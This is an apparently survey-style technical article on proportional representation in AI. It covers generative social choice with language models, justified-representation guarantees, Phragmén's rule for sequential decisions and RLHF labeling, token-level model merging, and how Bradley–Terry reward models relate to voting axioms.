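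In a second version, four voters leave the majority and two leave the minority, and each of the six votes only for themselves. The swap would now gain 9.3 points, too little for the search to continue, so the majority keeps all three seats. If those six ballots were prediction errors, a third of the real electorate would have no representative, which violates even JR. Exact PAV gives the minority its seat in both versions. The local search could do the same by making every swap that raises the score, but Kraiczy and Elkind prove that the number of swaps can then grow faster than any fixed power of k.

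## Can a guarantee hold when the options are texts that nobody has written yet?

Polis can only shortlist comments that participants have submitted. If thirty people share a view but each mixes it with a different complaint, the comment that would unite them may not exist. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats every possible statement on a topic as a candidate. A slate of k statements then has to withstand objections based on any text, including texts that nobody has written. The paper's example of a fixed list is the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered voters nothing between the status quo and a clean break.

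### Two queries instead of a list

No voting rule can read through an endless list of candidates, and nobody could rate them all. Fish and colleagues replace the list with two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement, and returns the person's rating of that statement.
- A generative query takes a group and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

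For a group of 80 people and r = 20, the generative query looks for a statement that 20 of them rate highly, whatever the other 60 think. With r = 80, it looks for a statement acceptable to everyone. The researchers first prove what follows if the answers to these queries are exact, then test how well a language model can supply them from people's written survey responses.

### Balanced justified representation

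The guarantee is called balanced justified representation (BJR). A slate satisfies it if we can assign one statement to each person so that every statement represents n/k people, up to rounding, and no group has a valid objection. A group of at least n/k people has a valid objection if there are a statement α and a rating level θ such that

- every member rates α at θ or higher, and
- every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

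In the 60/30/10 election, BJR requires the proportional result of six, three and one, while JR does not. With only five statements for the a-voters, ten of them would have to take a statement meant for somebody else, and ten people are a quota. (A slate may contain the same statement more than once.)

BJR gives each person a claim to one statement because Fish and colleagues think of a statement as a whole viewpoint. They argue that if people could spread their claims over several statements, the slate would fill with vague, inoffensive ones. The common level θ is also necessary, because some populations would have no acceptable slate if a group could object whenever each member merely preferred α to their own statement.

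### Why exact answers are enough

Suppose that 100 people need a slate of five statements, so a quota is 20 people. The procedure repeats three steps until it has five statements:

1. Use a generative query with r = 20 to find a statement for the people who remain.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 remaining people who rate it highest, and assign it to them.
3. Remove those 20 people.

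This takes five generative queries and at most 300 discriminative ones.

To see why the result satisfies BJR, suppose a group of at least 20 people objects with a statement α at level θ. Consider the round in which the first member of the group received a statement. The whole group was still there at the start of that round, so at least 20 of the remaining people rated α at θ or higher. The generative query returned a statement that does at least as well, so the 20 people who received it all rate it at θ or higher. One of them is a member of the group, so the objection is invalid.

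The proof works for infinitely many candidates because it never enumerates them. It relies on the generative query to do all the searching, which is a very demanding assumption.

It also has to consider many people at once, and a language model can only read a limited amount of text. In the example, no number of queries about 16 or fewer people can guarantee even JR. Larger queries can still be impractical. Fish and colleagues prove that a guarantee for 6,000 people and five statements would take more than 10⁴³ generative queries if each query covered at most 750 people. In their hard cases, every small group has a separate statement that only its members like, which makes the few popular statements hard to find.

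Real opinions are probably more orderly. If the possible ratings have a finite VC dimension, each generative query needs only a random sample of people, and the sample's size doesn't depend on the population's. The required sample grows roughly with k⁴ times the VC dimension. That dimension is 4 if people and statements are points in three-dimensional space and people prefer closer statements. For arbitrary statements of 50 English words, it is at most about 1,000.

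### A slate on abortion

A later version of the paper describes a test with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In August 2024, 100 US residents answered open questions about abortion, summarized their position and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

For the discriminative query, GPT-4o received a participant's answers and four of the ratings, and predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

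The generative query was harder because GPT-4o could write a statement for a given group but was poor at finding people who would agree with each other. Fish and colleagues therefore used clustering to find groups, had the model write a statement for each, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. They also tested the writing step on 1,000 random groups of four people. In 79% of the groups, the best of four generated statements had a higher minimum rating than any of the members' own statements. GPT-4o again predicted these ratings, because the participants never saw the generated statements.

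The full procedure produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written when asked directly for a representative slate. The researchers assigned each statement to 20 people so as to maximise the average rating.

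| Result in the fresh sample | Full procedure | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who rated it 5 or 6 | 84 | 78 |
| People who rated it below 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group objecting with a statement from the other slate | 5 | 9 |

Both slates did well, and the gap between them is small. Much of the success may come from the topic, on which five statements can cover most positions, and from choosing the assignment after seeing the ratings. Neither slate faced an objection from close to 20 people, but this check covers only five alternative statements per slate. BJR covers all possible statements, and the researchers say they cannot settle whether either slate satisfies it.

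### What remains when the answers contain errors

In the follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a guarantee that weakens gradually as the answers get worse. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word budget. With 80 people and 160 words, each person has a share of two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. A popular view can get a longer statement or several statements.

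The procedure starts at the highest rating level and works down. At each level, it requests statements of various lengths that as many of the remaining people as possible would rate at least that highly. It adds a statement if its predicted supporters control enough words to cover its length. Errors can make the procedure miss a good statement. For example, the model may write something that 20 people would rate 6, but then predict that they would rate it 5. Each time the procedure moves down, it repeats its requests for the higher levels so that it can still find such a statement.

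The guarantee depends on four numbers:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- γ is the share of the best possible support that a generated statement is sure to reach.
- δ is how far supporters' ratings of a generated statement may fall below the requested level.
- μ is below 1 if the model only searches among statements shorter than the limit.

An objection is now valid only if the group is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and every member rates their assigned statement more than 2β + δ below θ. Suppose predictions are off by at most one point, generated statements reach at least 80% of the best possible support, and there are no other errors. In the example with 100 people and five statements of equal length, the guarantee then starts at groups of 25 instead of 20. If all 25 would rate some statement 6, at least one of them rates their assigned statement 4 or higher.

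The error β counts twice because a prediction that is too low can delay a good statement until the procedure has reached a lower level, and one that is too high can lead the procedure to assign somebody a statement they like less than expected. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on 2β + δ with answers of this quality. The factor 1/(γμ) is also close to the best possible when the slate contains many statements.

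We cannot use the measured error of 0.93 as β, because 0.93 is an average and β has to cover the worst prediction. A few errors of three points would raise 2β to six, the whole length of the scale, and make the guarantee empty. In simulations with random errors, the procedure did much better than this worst case.

The researchers also built a working version, PROSE, with GPT-4o. They ran it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 participants in a Polis discussion about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. For each data set, they took 100 statements that PROSE had generated during its runs and counted how many would give some group a valid objection under the exact guarantee. Between 5% and 19% did. When GPT-4o instead read all the texts and wrote a proportional slate directly, between 13% and 65% did.

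PROSE therefore reduced the number of objections but did not eliminate them on any data set. GPT-4o rated these slates, not reviewers or participants. It used a different and more expensive prompt, and its answers correlated only weakly with those PROSE had used. Both prompts were meant to predict the same preferences, so at least one must often be wrong.

### When the errors fall on a minority

Errors are most worrying when they affect one group more than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 people hold the majority view and 20 hold a minority view, which entitles the minority to one of five statements. The model is right about 95 people but wrongly expects the other five, all in the minority, to agree with the majority statement.

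In the first round, the procedure may assign the majority statement to 20 people who include these five. Only 15 minority members remain, too few for a statement of their own, so the next three statements also go to the majority. The last statement has to suit the remaining 15 minority members and five majority members, and may be a compromise that none of them supports. All 20 minority members then lack a statement they agree with, which violates even JR.

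The majority can withstand the opposite mistake because, unlike a minority that barely reaches the quota, it has members to spare. If the model wrongly expected five majority members to agree with the minority statement, up to 20 majority members could end up badly represented, but the other 60 would still have three statements that express their view.

Biased writing has a similar effect. If the model finds the best statement for the majority, but its statement for a minority gets only half the supporters it could, then γ is 0.5 and the guarantee covers only groups of at least 40 people. A group of 20 loses all protection, while a group of 80 is little affected.

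Boehmer and colleagues warn that language models may distort a slate in both ways. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal the problem, so testers need to identify who holds the minority view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 1,000 US responses about tariffs and about how AI changes life, and asked participants whether their stance was a minority one. Results for participants who said it was would be much more informative about β for a minority than the overall average is.

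For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on the finished slate and on statements that other participants wrote. The organizers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a group a valid objection. This check replaces predicted ratings with real ones. It protects a minority as long as one of its members has written down what the members share.

### Choosing among statements that people wrote

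Organizers can avoid generated text by choosing from participants' own statements. The list of candidates is then finite, and the rules for committee elections apply, including those that Halpern and colleagues designed for incomplete votes. The guarantee becomes narrower, because a group can object only by proposing a statement that somebody submitted.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) uses JR as a constraint on how a platform ranks comments. The platform can pick the most civil or engaging comments, as long as the top k provide JR. When users' opinions fall into a few groups, the constraint only slightly reduces how civil or engaging the chosen comments are. In a test on comments about campus protests from the discussion platform Remesh, the constraint clearly improved representation without lowering other measures of conversational quality.

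If two popular opinions are enough to satisfy JR, the other five places on a list of seven can go to any opinions, as Hafid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. BJR fixes this but allows several statements that make the same point, which wastes space on a short list. Hafid and colleagues compared several selection methods and found that none was best on every criterion. Their own rule, which builds on social choice, gave the best balance between proportional representation and diversity.

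Even people's support for their own statements is uncertain. Polis records authors as agreeing with whatever they submit. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), an analysis of 119 Polis conversations, used authors' earlier votes to predict how they would have voted on their own statements. It predicted that the author would have disagreed with 18.5% of the 6,980 statements with enough data. Some of these predictions are surely wrong, but people may also submit statements to see how others react.

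### Opinions as points in space

When most participants have not voted on most statements, researchers often estimate agreement from the texts themselves. An embedding model maps each text to a point in space, with similar texts close together. The clustering guarantees, such as the α-core, then apply to slates of statements.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, object that standard embeddings measure similarity of meaning, while the guarantees need distances that reflect agreement. "The city should ban cars from the centre" and "The city should not ban cars from the centre" have nearly the same words and topic but express opposite preferences. Because similar texts often express similar preferences, standard embeddings can look reliable until they are tested on pairs like this. The theorem still holds for the measured distances, but a slate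 that satisfies it could give opponents of the ban a statement supporting the ban.

In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) choose from a finite list of texts that a model writes on behalf of real people. When the chatbot they study receives a contentious question, it asks simulations of individuals for their views, gets one candidate response from each, and combines a few of the responses into its reply.

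The reward PJR+ guarantee applies to any group of ℓ quotas of people who all value the same unselected response at t or more. It requires that at least ℓ of the selected responses each be worth t or more to somebody in the group. A version of the expanding approvals rule that gradually lowers t always satisfies this guarantee.

Generating 1,000 responses to keep ten would be too slow for a chatbot. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the system can instead choose ten people first and simulate only them, but the guarantee is then weaker by an amount that depends on how far the simulations differ from the people they represent. The proof assumes that a person's reward for a response depends only on how closely two vectors align, one for the response and one for the person's view of the question. Under this assumption, simulating a random sample of the population is enough to give everyone an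 approximate guarantee, and the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population.

They tested the method on political questions from Remesh and on personal dilemmas from Reddit. It satisfied a metric version of the guarantee more often than k-means or random selection. But they had no access to people's actual rewards, so the tests measure how well the chosen responses represent the other simulations.

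### Auditing the questions put to experts

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens discusses an issue in small groups, and each group proposes questions for a panel of experts. Moderators choose the few there is time to ask. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited these choices in 12 sessions from three deliberations, one on US democratic reform and two on AI. In each session, the groups proposed between 48 and 293 questions, and the moderators chose 7 to 11.

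The audit treats each proposed question as a voter and measures its support for another question by the similarity of their embeddings. A group has a valid objection if some proposed question's similarity to every member exceeds a threshold τ, while no question on the slate exceeds τ for any member. The JR value of a slate is the size of the largest such group divided by the quota. A value below 1 means the slate provides JR.

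| How the slate was chosen | JR values across sessions | Sessions above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average) | 1.08–1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Human moderators | 0.74–2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4o summary questions (average of 100 slates) | 0.55–1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| Best of those 100 slates | 0.28–0.58 | 0 of 12 |
| Best choice among proposed questions | 0.24–0.53 | 0 of 12 |

Moderators usually did better than chance, but in three sessions their slate was less representative than an average random one. In the worst case, from a 2023 forum on AI chatbots, about 60 of the 293 proposed questions formed a group with a valid objection, when a group of 27 would have been large enough to object. The best slate of generated questions beat the best slate of proposed questions in three sessions, equalled it in three and did worse in six, so generated questions have no clear advantage here. De and colleagues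 note that using participants' own questions may help with trust.

The slates in the last two rows have an advantage because the researchers selected them for their low JR values. Slates optimized with one embedding model also scored well with others, so the result does not depend on a single model. All of these models could still be wrong about what participants wanted to know, and nobody checked with the participants. The problem is probably smaller for questions than for opinions, since supporters and opponents of a reform may both want to know what it would cost.

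## Can a system that decides repeatedly give each group its share of decisions?

A committee can give a minority one of its seats, but a system that makes one decision at a time can only give the minority its share over many decisions. Peters illustrates the problem with RLHF. Suppose that 60% of raters strongly dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If the majority decides every prompt, all the labels will be against emojis. A proportional rule would favor emojis on about 40% of prompts. To do this, the rule must take into account which raters got their way on earlier prompts.

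### A guarantee over many rounds

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2026) studies a model with n voters and T rounds. In each round, each voter approves some of that round's alternatives, and a rule chooses one. A voter's utility is the number of rounds in which they approve the chosen alternative, so every round counts the same.

Their main axiom adapts PJR. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve some common alternative. If a group agrees in k rounds and contains at least ℓ × n/k of the n voters, the axiom requires at least ℓ rounds in which some member approves the decision. For example, if 40% of the voters agree in 50 out of 100 rounds, at least one of them must approve the decision in at least 20 rounds, though not necessarily the same member each time. Those 20 can include rounds in which the group disagrees.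 Peters's 2024 article calls this axiom strong PJR to distinguish it from a weaker version that covers only groups that agree in every round.

In committee elections, a group with ℓ quotas only has to share ℓ candidates to qualify for representation. A construction by Chandak and colleagues shows that no rule could always meet the guarantee if the same condition applied to repeated decisions. Suppose 800 voters make 40 decisions, so a quota is 20 voters. In each of the first four rounds, every group of 100 voters has its own alternative, which only its members approve. In the other 36 rounds, each voter approves a different alternative. The decisions can satisfy at most 4 × 100 + 36 = 436 voters. Any 100 of the remaining voters make up five quotas and agree in four rounds, but they approve none of the decisions. PJR avoids the contradiction because it entitles them to only half a decision,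 which it rounds down to zero.

The more generous condition is achievable when every round has two alternatives and everyone approves at least one. RLHF comparisons usually have this form.

### Phragmén's rule, round by round

Phragmén's method of 1894 satisfies PJR when applied to rounds. Each decision adds one unit of load, which is divided among voters who approve it, and each voter's load accumulates across rounds. In each round, the rule chooses the alternative whose unit can be divided so that the highest total load among the voters who receive a share is as low as possible. Supporters with low loads receive their shares first.

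Suppose three voters always oppose emojis and two always want them:

| Round | Load of each opponent if they win | Load of each emoji fan if they win | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | no emojis |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | emojis |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | no emojis |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | emojis (tie) |
| 5 | 1 | 3/2 | no emojis |

The opponents get three decisions and the fans get two. If the tie in round 4 is broken the other way, the fans win round 5 instead.

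To see why PJR always holds, suppose that 40 out of 100 raters agree on ten prompts, which gives them a claim to four decisions, but only three decisions please any of them. Their loads then add up to at most 3. On each of the ten prompts, they could have shared the load for an answer they all approve without any of their loads rising above 4/40 = 0.1. The raters who took on the load for the winning answer must therefore also have stayed at or below 0.1.

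On at least seven of these prompts, only the other 60 raters took on load. Each of them took on at most 0.1 over those seven prompts, because their load was still at most 0.1 after it last increased. Together they took on at most 6 units, but seven decisions add 7 units, and this contradiction proves the guarantee. The rule doesn't use the number of rounds, so PJR also holds at every earlier stopping point.

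### How shared approvals can use up a group's share

PJR counts every decision a group member approves, including those that everybody wanted. Suppose a factual question follows each emoji prompt, and all five voters approve the same correct answer. The three opponents win the first emoji prompt and each take on a load of 1/3. The load from the factual answer goes first to the two emoji fans, until they also carry 1/3 each, and all five voters share the rest equally. Everyone now has a load of 0.4.

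With equal loads, the opponents win the next emoji prompt too, and the cycle repeats, so no answer ever contains an emoji. The fans still approve half of all decisions, which is more than their 40% share, so PJR holds.

Peters notes that it is unclear what proportionality should mean when raters' judgments mix objective quality with personal taste. A developer could restore the 3 to 2 split by applying the rule only to prompts where raters disagree about taste, but somebody would have to decide which prompts those are.

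### What each rule needs to know in advance

Chandak and colleagues compare Phragmén's rule with two others that have stronger guarantees in committee elections:

| Rule | What it needs before the first decision | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Phragmén's rule | nothing about later rounds | PJR |
| Method of Equal Shares | the number of rounds | weak EJR |
| PAV | all ballots for all rounds | EJR |

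EJR requires that at least one member of the group approves at least ℓ decisions. Weak EJR requires this only for groups that agree in every round.

Phragmén's rule can violate even weak EJR. In one example, each of ten voters casts the same ballot in all ten rounds. Three approve a and b, four approve a and c, two approve b and c, and one approves only b. The rule alternates between a and b. The six voters who approve c have a claim to six decisions, but each approves only five. PJR holds because together they approve all ten.

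The Method of Equal Shares has the opposite weakness. Suppose 100 voters make ten decisions. The method gives each voter one unit of money and charges ten units for each decision. In the first seven rounds, 70 voters approve a and 30 approve b. In the last three, the 70 approve c, while each of the 30 approves a different alternative. The 70 can buy a for 1/7 each, while b would cost the 30 1/3 each, so a wins all seven rounds. The 70 then have no money left, and the 30 still have all of theirs but no longer agree on anything to buy. Most methods for filling the remaining rounds choose c, so the 30 get nothing. PJR entitles them to two decisions, which they get under Phragmén's rule because it chooses b twice in the first seven rounds.

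Chandak and colleagues credit *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) with the proof that no rule can satisfy EJR if it sees each round's ballots only when the round arrives, even if it knows the number of rounds. The versions of EJR+ and FJR in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) imply EJR, so they cannot be guaranteed in that setting either, although some sequence of decisions always satisfies them. It is unknown whether a rule can satisfy weak EJR without knowing the number of rounds. Such a rule would also solve an open problem about committees by giving a rule that satisfies EJR and never drops a member when the committee grows.

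Proportional rules also give voters a reason to misreport. A voter who likes a decision that will pass anyway can withhold approval and have more influence over later decisions. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) shows that under Phragmén's rule, such a voter can gain only in later rounds. Letting voters take turns to decide removes the incentive and falls short of PJR by no more than a constant number of decisions, but it ignores compromises that many voters would approve.

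### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on virtual democracy, where models predict people's votes. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whether a self-driving car should swerve or stay in its lane when either choice would injure somebody. Each respondent had made only about 13 comparisons, too few to train an accurate personal model, so they trained one preference model for each of 197 countries and gave each model one vote. For comparison, they trained a combined model on 100 responses from each country and used it alone to make the decisions.

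Each trial had 100 rounds. When the researchers drew alternatives at random, the countries' models mostly agreed, and every rule except taking turns did about equally well. The researchers then drew alternatives only from the 500, out of 240,000, that the models ranked most differently. The table gives mean results over 1,000 trials in which each round had 100 alternatives and each country approved its favourite. Utility at the 25th percentile is the level below which the worst-off quarter of countries fall. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when all countries do equally well.

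| Method | Average utility | Utility at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Combined model | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| PAV | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Phragmén's rule | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Taking turns | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The proportional rules' Gini coefficients are only 0.01 or 0.02 lower here, although the paper describes them as much smaller. The rules help the worse-off countries slightly but lower average utility by a larger amount.

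The result was clearer on real ballots from the 2022 elections in Shasta County, California. The data covered 41 districts, with an average of 32 contests and 1,682 voters per district. Under approval voting, which is close to the rule the county uses, voters at the 25th percentile approved of 25% of the outcomes, and the average across voters was 60%. PAV raised the 25th percentile to 34% and lowered the average only to 58%. Phragmén's rule also reached 34%, with an average of 55%.

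In the setting shown in the table, the combined model made the same choice as approval voting in 87% of rounds, but agreed with PAV in only 76%. Its decisions were not proportional, even though every country contributed the same amount of data.

In an earlier system, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) trained a model for each Moral Machine respondent and averaged the models' parameters. Peters describes the system's voting method as Borda-style and majoritarian. Chandak and colleagues cite work by Feffer and colleagues (2023) showing that such averaging can give minority preferences too little weight.

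In the emoji example, if 60 models give emojis a weight of −1 and 40 give them +1, the average is −0.2, so the averaged model rejects emojis every time. If the 40 gave them +2 instead, the average would be +0.2, and the averaged model would favour emojis every time. Neither result is proportional. Using the Borda count directly doesn't help, since with two options it is the same as a majority vote. The 2026 experiment did not include the Borda count, so its evidence against majoritarian rules comes from approval voting and the combined model.

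### Merging language models token by token

Peters also proposes using Phragmén's rule to combine language models, which write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, every model would approve all the next tokens to which it gives more than some minimum probability, and the rule would choose one. A committee could draft a compromise document this way, with each member represented by a model instructed to argue for them.

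The unit of voting is hard to choose. If models vote on tokens, a majority can overrule a minority model in the middle of a sentence. A minority with a 40% share of the tokens may also get less than 40% of the content, because the commas, articles and word endings that every model approves count toward its share. Voting on whole sentences avoids these problems, but two models rarely write the same sentence, so the vote can no longer be used to find what they agree on.

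Models may also divide text into different tokens. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) handles this by letting each model keep its own tokens and requiring only that the resulting strings don't conflict.

Another problem is that each model's next prediction depends on all the text written so far. Peters imagines a model instructed to use as many emojis as possible. After losing hundreds of votes, it may predict that a text without emojis will continue without them, and so approve the same tokens as the majority. PJR would still hold for the model's reported approvals, but those approvals would no longer reflect its instruction to use emojis.

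Another obstacle is that running n models takes at least n times as much computation as running one, and many commercial services would require a new request, with the whole text so far, for every token. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes the usual way to combine models, which is to take a weighted average of their next-token probabilities and draw a token from the result. In principle, picking one model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and drawing the token from that model gives the same probabilities, so only one model has to run for each token. Phragmén's rule cannot use this shortcut because it needs every model's approvals in every round.

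There seems to be no published test of Phragmén's rule on tokens. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) comes closest. It represents each participant with a language model prompted with that person's opinion. A participant's utility for a complete statement is the probability that their model would write it. The method finds the lottery over statements that maximizes the product of everyone's expected utilities, then converts it into next-token probabilities.

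The lottery is in a version of the core, meaning that no group of participants has a valid objection to it. A group of 40% of the participants, for example, may propose its own lottery, but with only 40% of the total probability. Its objection is valid if this would make some member better off and none worse off. The guarantee applies to complete statements, so a majority cannot overrule a minority partway through one. But the lottery produces only one statement, and a minority may get nothing from any particular draw.

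Blair and Larson confirmed the guarantee on an artificial example with three options at each of four steps, or 81 possible statements. With 50 steps there would be about 7 × 10²³. The method can be limited to some of them, but the guarantee then doesn't account for the rest, and the loss from leaving them out has no upper limit.

For a single statement, they instead searched for the text that maximizes the probability assigned by the least satisfied participant's model. On three issues, their best search had an average score of 2.87, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of four ordinary samples (lower is better). However, the search optimized this same score, and it does not guarantee proportional representation. In a separate test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the models' probabilities correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

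### Treating prompts as rounds in RLHF

In Peters's proposal for RLHF, each prompt is a round, the raters are the voters, and Phragmén's rule or a similar one determines which answer to label as better. An earlier proposal by Conitzer and colleagues also combines several raters' rankings before training, but it treats each prompt separately, so the same majority can win every time.

To keep track of loads, the developer must know which judgments came from the same rater. Most of the alignment methods in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* use only the share of the population that prefers one answer to another, which omits this information. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* notes that annotators sometimes provide only a few comparisons each, although newer datasets collect much more from each person. Holding a vote also requires several raters to judge the same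 prompt.

Even perfectly proportional labels may have no effect on the reward model. Suppose the labels favour answers without emojis on 60% of prompts and answers with emojis on 40%, and nothing else about the prompts or answers predicts which. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit gives answers without emojis a score that is higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

on every prompt. A system that always picks the answer with the higher score would then never use emojis. Fitting the reward model to the raters' original votes would give the same 0.41, because 60% of those votes also oppose emojis. The proportional rule would have changed nothing.

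The reward model could preserve the proportions if the decisions followed a pattern it can learn. A developer could, for instance, assign the emoji decisions to casual conversations. Phragmén's rule doesn't do this by itself, because when each rater's approvals are the same on every prompt, the order of the prompts determines which prompts get emojis. The developer could also try to preserve the proportions in the policy, which is the aim of *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025).

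*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the general problem that fitting a Bradley–Terry model averages over the whole dataset and acts much like the Borda count when raters have different preferences. The combined Moral Machine model also made majoritarian choices, although its training data came directly from respondents rather than from a proportional vote.

Nobody seems to have published a test of treating prompts as rounds either, but some related work changes other parts of RLHF. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses a dataset that would suit such a test, with 60 simulated raters who each judged 15 to 18 of the same 20 prompts. Its method keeps different groups' preferences separate while learning rewards, but doesn't hold a vote on each prompt. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights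 raters so that the feedback matches a demographically representative panel. This corrects for who takes part, but if the population is split 60 to 40 on emojis, the majority can still win on every prompt.

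## Can one reward model satisfy voting axioms?

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it puts the answers to a prompt in one order for everybody. Under Pareto optimality (PO), that order must respect every unanimous preference. Under pairwise majority consistency (PMC), if the majority preferences over all pairs form a ranking, the order must match it. In ordinary elections, a rule can easily satisfy both, as does the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Whether a reward model can do the same depends on how freely its scores can vary.

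### When every answer can have its own score

Developers fit a reward model by minimizing a loss, which is a total of penalties. Each time an annotator prefers answer a to answer b, the Bradley–Terry loss adds

ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

The penalty is about 0.31 if a leads by one point, 0.69 if the two tie, and 1.31 if b leads by one point.

If any answer can have any score and the data cover every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a tiny change to one answer's score cannot reduce the loss, so the share of comparisons the answer wins in the data equals the share the model predicts. The predicted share rises with the answer's score, so answers that win more often have higher scores. The share of wins is the Borda count on a different scale.

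An answer that everyone prefers to another always gets more Borda points, so free scores satisfy PO. They can still violate PMC, as an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. The Bradley–Terry fit scores red about 0.31 above blue and 1.55 above green. But three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours, and all five prefer red to green, so PMC requires the order blue, red, green.

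There is a case for red, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which critics say can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the model. With free scores, this produces the Copeland ranking, which puts blue first. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice when it violates so many axioms. They show that weighting the loss by majorities satisfies both PO and PMC if scores are free, and that ordinary RLHF satisfies PMC when each comparison has only one annotator. In the second case, the "majority" on a pair is one person's choice, which may differ from what most people would have chosen.

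The Borda count also depends on how many versions of an answer are on the list. Suppose the list contains four shades of blue that nobody can tell apart, so each comparison between two shades gives both half a point. Each shade now has 13.5 points and red has 13, so blue wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models often write many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number in the data may depend only on how the developer sampled them.

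*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit is sensitive to such near-copies, and corrects this with weights. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so neighbouring shades of blue share one region's weight. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. Adding a near-copy then hardly changes the other scores, as long as preferences change gradually across the space. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the weighted fit much less than the standard one. The result depends on how the developer measures distance between answers.

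### When features tie the scores together

A real reward model cannot choose each score separately, because it has to score answers that no annotator has seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study this restriction in a model they call linear social choice. Each candidate c is an answer with a fixed list of numbers x, its features. A language model can supply these if we remove its last layer and read off what that layer would have received. The reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

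r(c) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Each voter also ranks the candidates by a linear function with their own weights. A voting rule takes the voters' rankings and must return a ranking that some set of weights produces.

Most rankings do not meet this condition. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the simplest example, which has one feature and three candidates a, b and c with feature values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them c, b, a, and a negative weight ranks them a, b, c. No weight produces any of the other four rankings, because b is always in the middle.

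A second feature allows more rankings, but still only a small fraction of those possible. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and each pair ties along one line through the origin in the plane of possible weights. These 45 lines divide the plane into at most 90 sectors, each with its own ranking, while ten candidates have about 3.6 million possible rankings. With d features, every ranking is possible if there are at most d + 1 candidates and their features are in general position, but a reward model has to score far more answers than it has features.

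A single reward model may be unable to produce even the majority's ranking. In an example by Ge and colleagues, three voters rank seven candidates, each described by three features. Candidates p1, p2 and p3 each have a 1 in the feature matching their number and zeros elsewhere. Candidates n1, n2 and n3 are the same except that they have −1 in place of the 1. The seventh candidate, m, has 1/4 in every feature.

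| Voter's weights | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.2, 0.1 | p1, m, p2, p3, n3, n2, n1 |
| 0.2, 1, 0.1 | p2, m, p1, p3, n3, n1, n2 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 1 | p3, m, p1, p2, n2, n1, n3 |

Two of the three voters prefer m to any given rival, and the majority preferences form the ranking m, p1, p2, p3, n3, n2, n1. But no linear reward can put m first. The score of m is a quarter of the sum of three weights, so it is at most three quarters of the largest absolute value among them, while one of the p- or n-candidates always scores that full absolute value. Ge and colleagues therefore apply PMC only when some linear reward can produce the majority ranking.

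### How a good fit can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss violates both PO and PMC in some elections, even if the data contain every voter's complete ranking. The same is true for a broad class of convex losses. Nasipuri and colleagues point out an incorrect vector in the proof, but the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

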